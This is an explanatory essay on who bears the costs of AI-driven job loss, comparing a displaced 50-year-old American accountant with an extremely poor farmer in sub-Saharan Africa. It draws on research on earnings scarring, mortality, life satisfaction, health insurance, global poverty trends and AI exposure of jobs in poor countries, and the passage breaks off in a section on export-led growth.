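# Who bears the costs of AI job loss, and whose welfare should come first: middle-aged professionals or the poor in low-income regions

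## What is being compared, and over what period?

Displacement is the loss of a job because a machine now does the work or nobody needs it done any longer. Artificial intelligence (AI) may displace many office workers within a few years. It may also raise incomes and make medicine, schooling and expert advice far cheaper, but those benefits could come later than the job losses and go to different people. The transition period is the time between AI displacing many workers and its benefits becoming cheap and widely available.

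Two groups could do badly in those years. Middle-aged professionals may see their careers end ten or fifteen years early. Most people in low-income regions have no such careers to lose, but they may wait longest for the income, medicine and internet access that AI could help bring. Anyone with money or influence to use in the transition will want to know how the two groups compare.

### An accountant and a farmer

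The professional in this example is a 50-year-old accountant in the United States. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, which draws on government data for 2025, puts median pay for accountants and auditors at $83,680 a year, and a quarter of them earn more than $109,810. The figures are not split by age, but with twenty-five years of experience she could well be in the upper part of that range. She may never lose her job, and O*NET still marks her occupation "Bright Outlook", a label for work with fast projected growth or many openings. The example assumes that her firm lets her go after finding that software can close the books with a few people checking it, and that she finds no comparable job. Labour-market research would have to establish how often this happens to people her age and how it affects their later earnings and health.

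The farmer works a small plot in a low-income country in sub-Saharan Africa, and his household lives on a little under $3 per person per day, the international line for extreme poverty. The World Bank (2026), in its September update of the global figures, defines the line as $3.00 in 2021 purchasing power parity. This measure adjusts for lower local prices, so $3 represents what three dollars would have bought in America in 2021. Living below the line is associated with unmet basic needs such as food and shelter (Mahler, 2026, *Extreme Poverty*). If the accountant supports a household of three on the median wage, her pay before tax comes to about $76 per person per day. After allowing for inflation since 2021, that is more than twenty times what the farmer's household has.

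He is a fairly typical poor person. The World Bank's *How has the profile of extreme poverty changed over the last decade*, which uses data for 2023, reports that nearly three-quarters of the extreme poor live in the countryside, and that 53 percent live in rural sub-Saharan Africa, which has a tenth of the world's population. Children under 15 make up 46 percent of the extreme poor. Low-income countries hold 44 percent, up from 23 percent a decade earlier, so more than half still live in countries somewhat better off than his. The World Bank's *Education and urbanization alone may not end global extreme poverty* adds that the poor are increasingly people with little schooling, and that poverty in sub-Saharan Africa has fallen only slightly as education has improved and cities have grown.

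### How many people are in extreme poverty

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates that 811 million people, about one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day this year. About 3.7 billion, nearly half the world, live on less than $8.30, and one bad shock could push most of them back into deeper poverty. These numbers are uncertain because surveys run only to 2024, and the figures for 2025 and 2026 are estimates from national accounts. The 2024 figures can change too. In September the World Bank cut its count for that year from 847 million to 824 million, mainly because a new survey in South Asia replaced an extrapolation.

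The share of the world's population living in extreme poverty fell from about 60 percent in 1950 to 10 percent in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. China and India account for most of the fall since 1990. But progress has nearly stopped over the past decade. If the pace of 2000 to 2013 had continued, 243 million fewer people would be poor today. In sub-Saharan Africa, 43 percent of people are in extreme poverty this year, according to World Bank estimates charted by Our World in Data.

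Consumption among those who remain poor has hardly risen either. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that it averaged $1.80 a day in 1990 and averages $1.95 now, while the world average went from $13 to $22. This is partly because anyone who rises above $3 leaves the group, so the group's average can never pass $3. The average has even fallen over the past decade, which may be partly because people near the line climbed out while the poorest stayed behind. But the World Bank also finds that between 2019 and 2025 consumption growth among the poorest in sub-Saharan Africa was close to zero, and that consumption at the bottom fell in the region made up of the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan.

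Future poverty rates are less certain. If each economy keeps growing as it did from 2010 to 2019, the World Bank expects both the number and the share of people in extreme poverty to be higher in 2030 than today. The UN's *No poverty* projects that the share will fall slightly, to about 9 percent. The World Bank thinks an increase by 2050 is likely on current trajectories, though the rate would drop to 1.2 percent if every country matched South Korea's historical pace. The World Bank's 2030 projections make no separate allowance for AI, so they give a rough idea of the farmer's prospects if AI does nothing for him.

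### How long the transition might last

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, models the early part of the transition through three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. In each, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity and forces displaced workers to look for jobs in other occupations. Under "modest" change, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. Under "substantial" change, GDP rises by 8 percent by 2030 and cognitive employment falls by 4 percent, which is roughly what the median respondent expected in the paper's survey of American adults. Under "extreme" change, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one cognitive worker in five is unemployed. The most important point is how widely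 the scenarios differ, since dismissals like the accountant's are rare under modest change but common under extreme change.

Growth in the extreme scenario would not by itself raise workers' total income. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) makes the reassuring point that a falling labour share need not mean falling labour income. If GDP without AI is 100, labour receives 60. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 132.4 and labour's share is 45.2 percent, so labour receives 59.8, almost the same amount, while all other income rises from 40 to 72.6. But labour's total can stay level while an accountant loses her salary and someone in another trade gets a rise. The extra income goes to the owners of capital, and some of it is AI rents, the income of those who own the models, chips and data centres.

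Nobody can date the end of the transition. Elon Musk has said that work will be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15 (Knight 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). At the White House on 29 September 2026, he predicted an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income" and better medical care for everyone in the world than anyone in the room then had. *Elon Musk* (Hilotin 2026) lists conditions that would all have to be met for this to happen, including cheap and reliable humanoid robots, plentiful energy and computing capacity, and AI medicine that is demonstrably superior in many areas. If Musk's dates are right, the accountant will be between 60 and 70 when abundance comes, so the transition would take up the rest of her working life.

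Others who expect great gains attach conditions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reports that the investor Vinod Khosla agrees that money may not matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Launching its *World Development Report*, the World Bank (2026) said developing countries could make a century's progress in a decade if their governments move quickly on electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. It warned that AI could otherwise widen the gaps between countries. These conditions are demanding, since nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa still have no reliable electricity.

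Some people do not expect abundance at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Some experts expect whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced AI to dominate everyone else. Others expect humanity to lose control of such a system and probably die out. The third camp, a broad one that ranges from very hopeful to gloomy, expects AI to take over some or most human tasks while leaving a recognisable economy in place. The comparison of accountant and farmer belongs mostly to this third camp, since extinction would take everything from both. The comparison assumes only that displacement comes well before wide benefit, so it does not depend on Musk's optimism and still applies if the benefit never comes and the farmer waits indefinitely.

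### Bearing the cost and having priority

Who bears the costs of AI job loss is a factual question, which economists call incidence, the term they also use for who really pays a tax. Whose welfare should come first is a moral question of priority. Public argument often confuses the two. Some people see AI displacing accountants and conclude that help should go to accountants, but bearing a cost doesn't settle who has the best claim on a limited budget. Others see that a farmer in a low-income region is far poorer and conclude that he must be the real victim of AI, though he was poor before it and might be just as poor without it.

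The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues are relevant to who bears the costs of AI job loss, but they cannot show who deserves help first. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone, everywhere, has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to it. If they are right, the farmer has a claim on AI's gains whether or not AI has made him worse off. The accountant has a claim too, so this alone does not give his priority. One of their arguments, from human rights and essential goods, does tend to favor him, because they say it loses its force once a person's underlying needs are met.

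### Falling and waiting

The accountant would also bear a different kind of cost from the farmer, because she would lose something she had, while he would wait longer for something he never had. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use the history of obstetric forceps to show how large the cost of waiting can be. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. A Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice. Women died in difficult births because of this delay, though they had not lost anything they once had.

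If the accountant's pay falls from *w* to *v* for *n* years, she loses *n* × (*w* − *v*). If a benefit worth *b* a year reaches the farmer *d* years late, the delay costs him *d* × *b*. To use invented but not absurd numbers, suppose that she finds work at $50,000 and keeps it for fifteen years. She loses about $505,000. Suppose also that better crop advice would be worth a dollar a day to his household and comes ten years late. He loses $3,650. Her loss is well over a hundred times greater in dollars, but a dollar brings him much more welfare than it brings her. Money is therefore a bad measure of the two losses, and the comparison depends heavily on how large a correction is made for this difference.

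The farmer's cost is harder to estimate than the professional's. Her old salary is on her payslip, while *b* and *d* are both guesses, and *d* depends on when the benefit should have reached him. If it should have reached him when people in rich countries got it, *d* is close to what economists call an adoption lag, the number of years by which one country trails another in using a technology for production. Another possible date is the earliest that good policy could have managed. Compared with a world without AI, he may bear no cost at all. So whether waiting counts as a cost of the transition depends on the baseline, and a tally of visible losses will tend to leave him out.

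People cannot always make up for a delay later. Hunger in early life stunts children, and nearly half of the extreme poor are children. Someone who dies before a medicine arrives never benefits from it. Whether a loss still matters more morally than a delay of equal size is a separate dispute. In practice, the same person can suffer both. The accountant may also be waiting for a cure, and the farmer can lose things he already has, such as aid. By the UN's count, grants aimed at reducing poverty fell by 8.7 percent between 2023 and 2024, though not necessarily because of AI.

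### People who fit neither group

Many people fall between the accountant and the farmer. A 22-year-old graduate may find that no firm will hire her because software now does the junior work. She has not been dismissed and may not be poor. Her situation looks more like waiting for an income than losing one, except that she had prepared for a career that others of her background had been able to count on.

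Call-centre staff in middle-income countries are in some ways worse placed than either example. Like the accountant, they can lose a job to AI, but they have much less to fall back on. According to Our World in Data, fewer than 2 percent of people in South Asia are in extreme poverty, but more than 80 percent live on between $3 and $10 a day. Worldwide, only 16.7 percent of the unemployed have any social protection, according to the UN. Neither a policy for displaced professionals in rich countries nor one for the extreme poor would cover a dismissed call-centre worker, though the second might once her savings ran out.

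The comparison also includes poor people in rich countries, where the poverty line is roughly $30 a day. That is ten times the international line, and around 80 percent of the world's people live on less than $30. A cleaner in Ohio on that income is much better off than the farmer but much worse off than the accountant. If the money for retraining accountants is taken from services she uses, she will be worse off.

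### What turns on the comparison

The most immediate decision is how to spend transition money. In *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026), Jacobs and Imas, two economists at Google DeepMind, assess eleven policies for managing the disruption. They judge each policy by welfare, resilience, the agency it leaves to people, feasibility, and how well it holds up across scenarios. Wage insurance for the accountant and a cash transfer to the farmer could both do well by these criteria, but a finance ministry or foundation with a fixed sum would still have to divide it between them.

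A larger question is how to share the revenue from AI, and Knight reports two proposals. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, long-term income support for "a significant fraction of the labor force" will probably be necessary, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers public wealth funds that give citizens a stake in AI's profits, or a "universal basic compute". Labour forces and citizenries are usually national, so these schemes would cover the accountant but not the farmer unless they reach across borders.

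The comparison also bears on how fast to deploy AI. Slower deployment might let the accountant reach retirement in her job, but it might also make the farmer wait longer for the benefits, though only if faster deployment in rich countries brings them to poor countries sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks a related question about when people now alive should want superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, which could save many of them from death but could also end in catastrophe. In his models, giving extra weight to benefits for the worse off, a view known as prioritarianism, makes the best date earlier. Bostrom weighs those benefits against the risk of catastrophe, and job loss would need a separate analysis. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who wants to slow AI down to protect displaced professionals, because the delay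 may harm people who are much worse off.

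## What does AI job loss cost a professional in middle age?

The accountant's estimated loss of about $505,000 assumes that her firm lets her go and that she then earns $50,000 a year until she is 65. There is now some early evidence on both assumptions. People over 35 who lose a job in an occupation exposed to AI seem to take longer than others to find work. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or assist with, and high exposure doesn't by itself mean that the jobs will disappear. Few experienced professionals seem to have lost their jobs to AI so far, and the clearest sign of AI job loss in American employment data is that firms are hiring fewer young people.

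### The first workers displaced from exposed jobs

Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, studied more than 15,000 people in the US who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. The data came from the Displaced Worker Supplement, a government survey that asks households every two years about involuntary job losses in the past three years and what happened afterward. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, compared with three weeks longer for younger people, who also went through fewer temporary jobs on the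 way.

Mei compares these workers with other people who lost jobs, so the five weeks are in addition to the usual losses from displacement. By itself, that is a modest loss, about $8,000 at an accountant's median pay. The estimates also warrant caution because people can lose exposed jobs for reasons other than AI, and some of these people would have lost theirs anyway. The government ran the latest survey in January 2026, when only people dismissed at the very start of 2025 could have been out of work for a year, so the 10-point figure is probably based on a small group or some extrapolation. The "35 and over" group also combines 36-year-olds with people close to retirement.

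The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), which draws on the same survey, has finer age bands but does not separate AI-exposed jobs from others. It covers 3.3 million people who had held a job for at least three years and lost it between 2023 and 2025. By January 2026, 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6 percent of those 65 and over. Some of the older people presumably chose to retire, so the gap overstates how much harder it was for them to find work. The accountant, at 50, is in the band with the highest of these rates, though near its upper end.

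Her profession would not obviously help her find another job. Among people who had worked in management, professional and related occupations, 65.3 percent had found work again, the same share as in production and transport. Among those from professional and related occupations, the share still unemployed had risen to 20.4 percent.

Fewer displaced workers now match their old pay when they find a new job. Of the long-tenured workers who lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 percent were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier. The bureau's summary does not break this figure down by age or give the typical size of the pay cuts.

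### Who has lost work so far

Across the whole workforce, however, young workers seem to be suffering more than experienced ones. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. They find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI is about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people their age in less exposed occupations, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer of them.

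The earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025) reported that employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations grew by 6 to 9 percent between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of the youngest group fell by 6 percent. One explanation is that AI is good at applying what people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, but much worse at replacing what they learn from years of practice. If so, the accountant's twenty-five years of experience protect her for now. Experience seems to give less protection in occupations with few college graduates, where the same kind of gap extends up to age 40.

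The Stanford researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it opened before AI was widely used, and their estimates are larger than those from national surveys. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). That explanation looks weaker now, because the gap has kept widening well after rates peaked, and the gap remains when the researchers control for exposure to rate increases.

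A November report by RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo helped to found after serving as Commerce Secretary, and the Burning Glass Institute also points to hiring. Its main estimate, as summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would have produced. The report says the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." The estimate depends on extending a fifteen-year trend through a pandemic, and the researchers say that interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. But white-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

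Layoffs are rare. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts them at 1.6 million in September, or 1 percent of payrolls, and new claims for unemployment benefit are at record lows. Companies have attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023, an average of roughly 5,000 a month, but only about 1,200 of those came this October, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Employers' explanations are poor evidence of how many jobs AI has replaced, because blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales, and a firm that does replace people with AI may prefer not to mention it.

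These findings can all be true. Suppose a company employs 1,000 accountants, 100 of them under 26. It normally hires 40 graduates a year, enough to replace the young accountants who leave or turn 26. This year it hires 20 and dismisses five of its 900 older accountants. The number of young accountants falls by 20 percent, while the older group shrinks by about half a percent, too little to notice in payroll data. Yet each of the five may be in serious trouble, and their long job searches will show up in a survey of displaced workers. The survey won't include the 20 graduates the company didn't hire, because they had no job to lose.

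The two problems are also connected, because a dismissed accountant has to find a new job when firms have cut hiring. The slowdown hardly affects her while she is employed, but once she loses her job she competes for fewer openings, often while expecting a higher salary than a new graduate would.

AI job loss probably does serious harm to the middle-aged professionals it affects, but at the moment it mostly affects other people. There is also a good case that lower-paid workers will be hit harder than accountants or graduates. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, forecasts that more than 70 percent of declining employment will be in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, mainly in office support, retail and transport. On that forecast, the clerk who processes an accountant's invoices is at greater risk than the accountant.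 Goldman Sachs, however, lists accountants and auditors among the occupations at higher risk of displacement.

Edlich and Slok (2026) compare 321 occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They find a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations where people use AI most, but no detectable effect on employment. The decline is concentrated among low earners, with no significant effect on top earners. These results seem to conflict with the Stanford study, which finds that employment has adjusted while base pay has changed little. The employment results may be easier to reconcile than the pay results, because totals for a whole occupation can hide a fall in employment among its youngest workers.

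The age pattern may not last. Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimates that up to 9 percent of American workers could be displaced over the whole transition, and he finds that most job losses from past automation came in recessions. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady during expansions, dropped in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Briggs also found that employment fell by an average of 25 percent in five years across 25 occupations that earlier technologies hit hard, including bookkeepers, payroll clerks and travel agents. A Chinese-language account of his note, *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰* (赵), adds that in 17 of the 25, the decline came more from people leaving or losing their jobs than from weaker hiring. If AI follows that history, the present slowdown in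 hiring is an early and fairly mild stage, and the accountant's risk will rise sharply in the next recession. Goldman's economists expect the larger effects after 2027.

### Earnings over the following decades

Nobody can yet measure how much losing a job to AI harms people over ten or twenty years, so estimates have to come from earlier job losses. Economists use the term "scarring" for the lasting harm that losing a job does to earnings, health and later employment.

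Mei and his colleague Jessica Rindels studied scarring from technology using government surveys that have followed more than 20,000 Americans, one cohort born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s. They identified the occupations that lost the most employment to technology in each decade and tracked people who lost jobs in them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* that these people's real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less over the next ten years than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Much of this came from moving down to more routine work that needed less analysis and fewer social skills, as an accountant would by taking a job processing expense claims.

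Losses were about half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers. The accountant has a degree and may live in a city, but she is not young, so it is unclear whether her losses would be above or below the average. People who had spent less time in the job they lost also did better, probably because their skills were less tied to one occupation. Only the older cohort has reached 50, so the evidence on people displaced at her age comes from a generation that mostly lost jobs to earlier software and machinery.

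Studies of mass layoffs find much bigger losses. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used Pennsylvania earnings records from the 1970s and 1980s. It compared workers who left a firm after at least six years, while the firm was cutting a large part of its workforce, with similar workers who stayed employed. The displaced workers' earnings began to slip about three years before they lost their jobs, fell steeply when they did, and were still about 25 percent below the expected level five years later. For an accountant on median pay, that would be about $21,000 a year.

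Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was a bad place to lose a job, because its steel industry was collapsing in a deep recession. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek, 2010) applied similar methods to Connecticut in better economic times and found long-run losses roughly half that size.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, measured how the cost of losing a job varies with the state of the economy. They used Social Security records for men aged 50 or under who had at least three years in their job and lost it in a mass layoff at a larger firm. They added up the earnings lost over twenty years, discounting later losses at 5 percent a year. The total was equivalent to 1.4 years of previous pay for men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent.

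At the median accountant's salary, those losses come to about $117,000 and $234,000. Discounted in the same way, the $505,000 loss in the original example is worth about $350,000, or a little over four years' pay. That is considerably more than the average loss from a mass layoff, even in a slump. Someone whose occupation is shrinking everywhere could still lose that much, but $117,000 to $234,000 is a better starting range for a typical loss.

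Very few people bear a loss on this scale. In the invented company, where five of 900 older accountants lose their jobs, a loss of $117,000 each averages about $650 per older accountant. Insurance against it would be cheap at present, if anyone sold it. Judging by past recessions, young people who cannot start their careers each lose less, but more of them are affected. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian men who left college in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first, and that the gap halved within five years and disappeared within ten. They recovered partly by moving to better employers, which was possible only because those employers were hiring. If AI permanently removes junior work, the comparison with a recession is too optimistic.

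A professional's loss could be smaller or larger than a factory worker's. It could be smaller because many of the Pennsylvanians lost a union wage premium that no other local employer would match, and because a professional has more general education and can more easily look for work in another city or online. It could be larger because a mass layoff usually leaves the occupation intact, so a welder from a closed plant can look for welding work elsewhere. If software can close the books at one firm, it can probably do so at the next, and then the accountant's experience loses value with every employer at once. A professional with a high salary also has more income to lose. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but Goldman's finding that technology-displaced workers do worse than other displaced workers is a reason not to assume the loss will be smaller.

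### Health and life satisfaction

Job loss can also shorten lives. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) linked the Pennsylvania earnings records to death records for men with long service. In the year after displacement, the men's death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The effect shrank quickly, but twenty years later the annual risk was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that increase persists, a man displaced at 40 loses 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Mortality tended to rise more among men whose earnings fell more.

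The doubled death rate starts from a low base. Roughly one American man in 200 dies at age 50, so doubling the risk for a year means about five extra deaths per thousand. Most of the lost life expectancy comes from the smaller increase that lasts for decades. This long-term increase is also the finding most open to doubt, because men with undiagnosed illness may have been more likely to lose their jobs or leave. To reduce this bias, the study concentrates on firms that lost a large share of their workforce.

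It is also uncertain whether the result applies to the accountant, because she is a woman. Eliason and Storrie (2009), in *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?*, studied people who lost jobs when Swedish workplaces closed. Men's mortality was 44 percent higher over the next four years, with no clear effect after that, and women's did not rise. The additional deaths among men occurred despite Sweden's public health care, so loss of medical cover cannot be the whole explanation. But because the study found no clear long-run effect, the American estimate of a year or more of lost life seems close to an upper limit for her.

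The evidence on life satisfaction is more consistent. Most of it comes from a long-running German survey that asks the same people every year to rate their lives, so researchers can compare each person's answers before, during and after unemployment. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, found that unemployment lowered men's satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain. The men clearly missed something else about having a job, whether status, company or a reason to get up, though this doesn't settle how much such goods are worth morally.

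*Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) used fifteen years of answers from more than 24,000 Germans to test whether people return to a personal baseline of satisfaction after becoming unemployed, as psychologists once thought. Satisfaction fell sharply and then partly recovered, but on average it did not return to its old level even after people found new jobs. Those who had been unemployed before took it just as hard the second time.

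Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) used more years of the same survey in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* and reached a somewhat different result. People adapted fully to a layoff as an event, as they did to divorce and widowhood, but there was little sign that men adapted to remaining unemployed. The length of the search is therefore especially important for someone in the accountant's position, since an extra two years would probably have a lasting effect on life satisfaction, while an extra five weeks may not.

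Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity: Retiring from Unemployment*, found that unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied when they officially retired, though people who retired from a job did not. The new retirees had no more to do than before, but nobody expected them to be working. A 60-year-old who loses a career can retire more easily than a 50-year-old. Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, found in British data that unemployment lowered people's well-being less when more of those around them were also out of work. If AI displaced professionals in large numbers, each might feel less ashamed but would also find it harder to get another job.

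### Savings, partners and benefits

A professional usually has more to fall back on than most people who lose their jobs. The Federal Reserve's *Survey of Consumer Finances* put the median net worth of American families headed by someone aged 45 to 54 at about $247,000 in 2022, counting homes and retirement accounts, and accountants probably have more. Still, the average loss for someone displaced in a weak labour market, about $234,000 on an accountant's pay, would use up nearly all of the median family's net worth.

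Much of this wealth is also hard to spend at 50. Americans who draw on a workplace retirement account before they are 59½ normally pay a 10 percent penalty on top of income tax. People who leave their employer in or after the year they turn 55 are exempt, but she is five years too young. She could borrow against her house, but lenders want proof of income, and she has just lost hers. She could sell it instead, but she will get less for it if many professionals in the same city are selling for the same reason.

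A partner's salary is probably the best protection, because it continues however long the job search takes. It doesn't help people who live alone, and it is less reliable when both partners do office work exposed to AI, as couples who met at university or at the office often do.

Unemployment benefit helps most with a short search. Most American states pay it for up to 26 weeks and replace about half of previous earnings, up to a cap that well-paid professionals usually hit. It would cover the extra month that Goldman found. But most of the long-run loss comes from years of lower pay in the next job, and the benefit stops when that job begins. Wage insurance, which pays part of the difference between an old salary and a new one, is designed for this loss, but hardly any American workers have it.

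The American system fails most clearly on health insurance, because people of working age mostly get it through a job. Federal law lets most people who leave a firm with 20 or more employees stay on its plan, generally for 18 months, but they must pay the whole premium plus a small fee. The *Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2025), from the health research group KFF, put the average family premium at about $27,000 a year, of which employees paid less than $7,000. The accountant's bill could therefore roughly quadruple when her salary stops. She may be able to join a partner's plan. Otherwise she can buy her own. Insurers cannot turn her down for being ill, but they can charge her more at 50 than they would charge a 25-year-old. Medicare, the public insurance for older people, normally starts at 65, so she may have to find cover for fifteen years.

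## What does the transition cost people in poor countries?

Most workers in poor countries don't have a job that today's AI could take over. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* estimates that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, could automate about 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 percent in high-income ones. Small-scale farming is not among those jobs, but AI could still harm small farmers by closing off better-paid work that their children might have found, or by making rich countries much richer long before it helps the farmers. Economists have some evidence on the first harm, while estimates of the second range from trivial to enormous.

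### Jobs that AI could do

The job estimates start from lists of tasks. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a background study for the World Bank's report, uses an index that the International Labour Organization (ILO) developed with a Polish research institute. The index covers nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official classification of occupations. Workers, experts and an AI model helped to score each task by how much of it generative AI could do. If nearly all the tasks in an occupation score high, as they might for a data-entry clerk, the job is open to automation. If some score high and others low, AI is more likely to help the worker than to replace her. Labour-force surveys then show how many people in each country do each job.

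By this method, AI could help with another 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, so many more people there could gain from it at work than could lose a job to it.

Low- and middle-income countries have roughly three billion workers, so the 4.5 percent estimate implies about 135 million automatable jobs there. The estimate for high-income countries implies about 90 million, out of a little over 600 million workers. Many of the 135 million jobs are in China and India, and few are in countries as poor as the farmer's.

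Using skills surveys from 46 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues found that workers in poorer countries do much less non-routine analytical work, the kind generative AI is best at assisting, than workers in the same occupation in richer countries. Besides measuring only exposure, the index ignores this difference by assuming that a bookkeeper in Mali does the same work as one in Poland. The usual estimates therefore overstate AI's effect in poor countries, including its potential benefits.

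However, these estimates assume that AI's abilities will not change. In one of the World Bank's scenarios for 2035, AI also learns routine manual work, and more than half of employment in low- and middle-income countries becomes exposed, compared with a quarter under moderate progress.

Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026) reports that the background study covers 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's employment. The study's most worrying result is that workers whose jobs AI could automate are mostly online already, even in low-income countries, while workers whom AI could help often have no adequate connection. A payroll clerk in the capital has a networked computer, which is all her employer needs to replace her with AI, but a village teacher who could use the same software to plan better lessons may have no signal.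 Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that the disruption may reach poor countries before the benefits do.

The exposed jobs are also among the best. In today's rich countries, office work gave many people, especially women, a way into secure employment. Gmyrek and colleagues fear a "white-collar bypass", in which poor countries automate these jobs before most of them exist. If that happens, a young woman who would have become a payroll clerk in 2032 would lose a great deal.

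### Hiring and outsourcing so far

The effects on hiring have been small in most poor countries. The World Bank reports a study of online job advertisements in 84 economies between 2021 and 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, advertisements for work that AI can easily replace fell clearly in high-income countries. Elsewhere the fall was much smaller and could have been chance. Online advertisements are a weak measure of hiring in countries where most people find work through relatives or are self-employed, but the difference fits with the low use of AI by firms there.

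Job listings fell more sharply in some places than the average. In South Asia, monthly listings fell by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations that AI can most readily replace. In China the decline was largest for entry-level and highly educated workers. As in the United States, young people looking for a first office job seem to be affected before experienced staff.

The evidence on outsourcing is mixed. Call centres worldwide employ fewer people than at their 2023 peak, yet employment in the Philippine industry, one of the largest, is still growing. On one big freelancing website, jobs going to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025. The World Bank cites that figure alongside studies in which AI increased outsourcing and others that found no measurable effect.

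AI could either cut or add call-centre jobs in poor countries. In one trial, an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support agents by 15 percent. If every agent in a call centre improved that much, the centre could handle the same calls with 13 percent fewer people. But each call would also cost less, and if clients sent over 15 percent more work as a result, the centre would have to hire. The Philippines may be benefiting from this extra demand, or it may be taking work from more expensive countries while the total shrinks. Neither would help once software can handle a customer's whole request, because clients would have little reason to pay anyone abroad. Freelancers probably feel the change first, since a client can stop buying from them overnight, while call centres tend to work under longer contracts.

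People who lose these jobs could lose a larger share of their income than the accountant. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, remote work for companies in rich countries pays two to four times the local manufacturing wage. Someone who moved from such a job to a factory would lose half to three-quarters of her pay, whereas the displaced workers in Pennsylvania earned about a quarter less after five years. She might not even find a factory job. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have set themselves up as exporters of services, in a region where youth unemployment exceeds 25 percent in some countries.

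### Exports as a way out of poverty

People who have not yet had a good job could lose the most from automation. Most countries that escaped poverty quickly in the past sixty years did so partly by selling goods to richer ones. A poor country has plenty of people willing to work for low wages, so foreign firms buy its shirts or have it assemble their radios. The factories bring in foreign currency, and their managers and workers learn skills that let the next factory make more complex goods. Wages rise, and the country moves on to cars or electronics, as China did on a huge scale.

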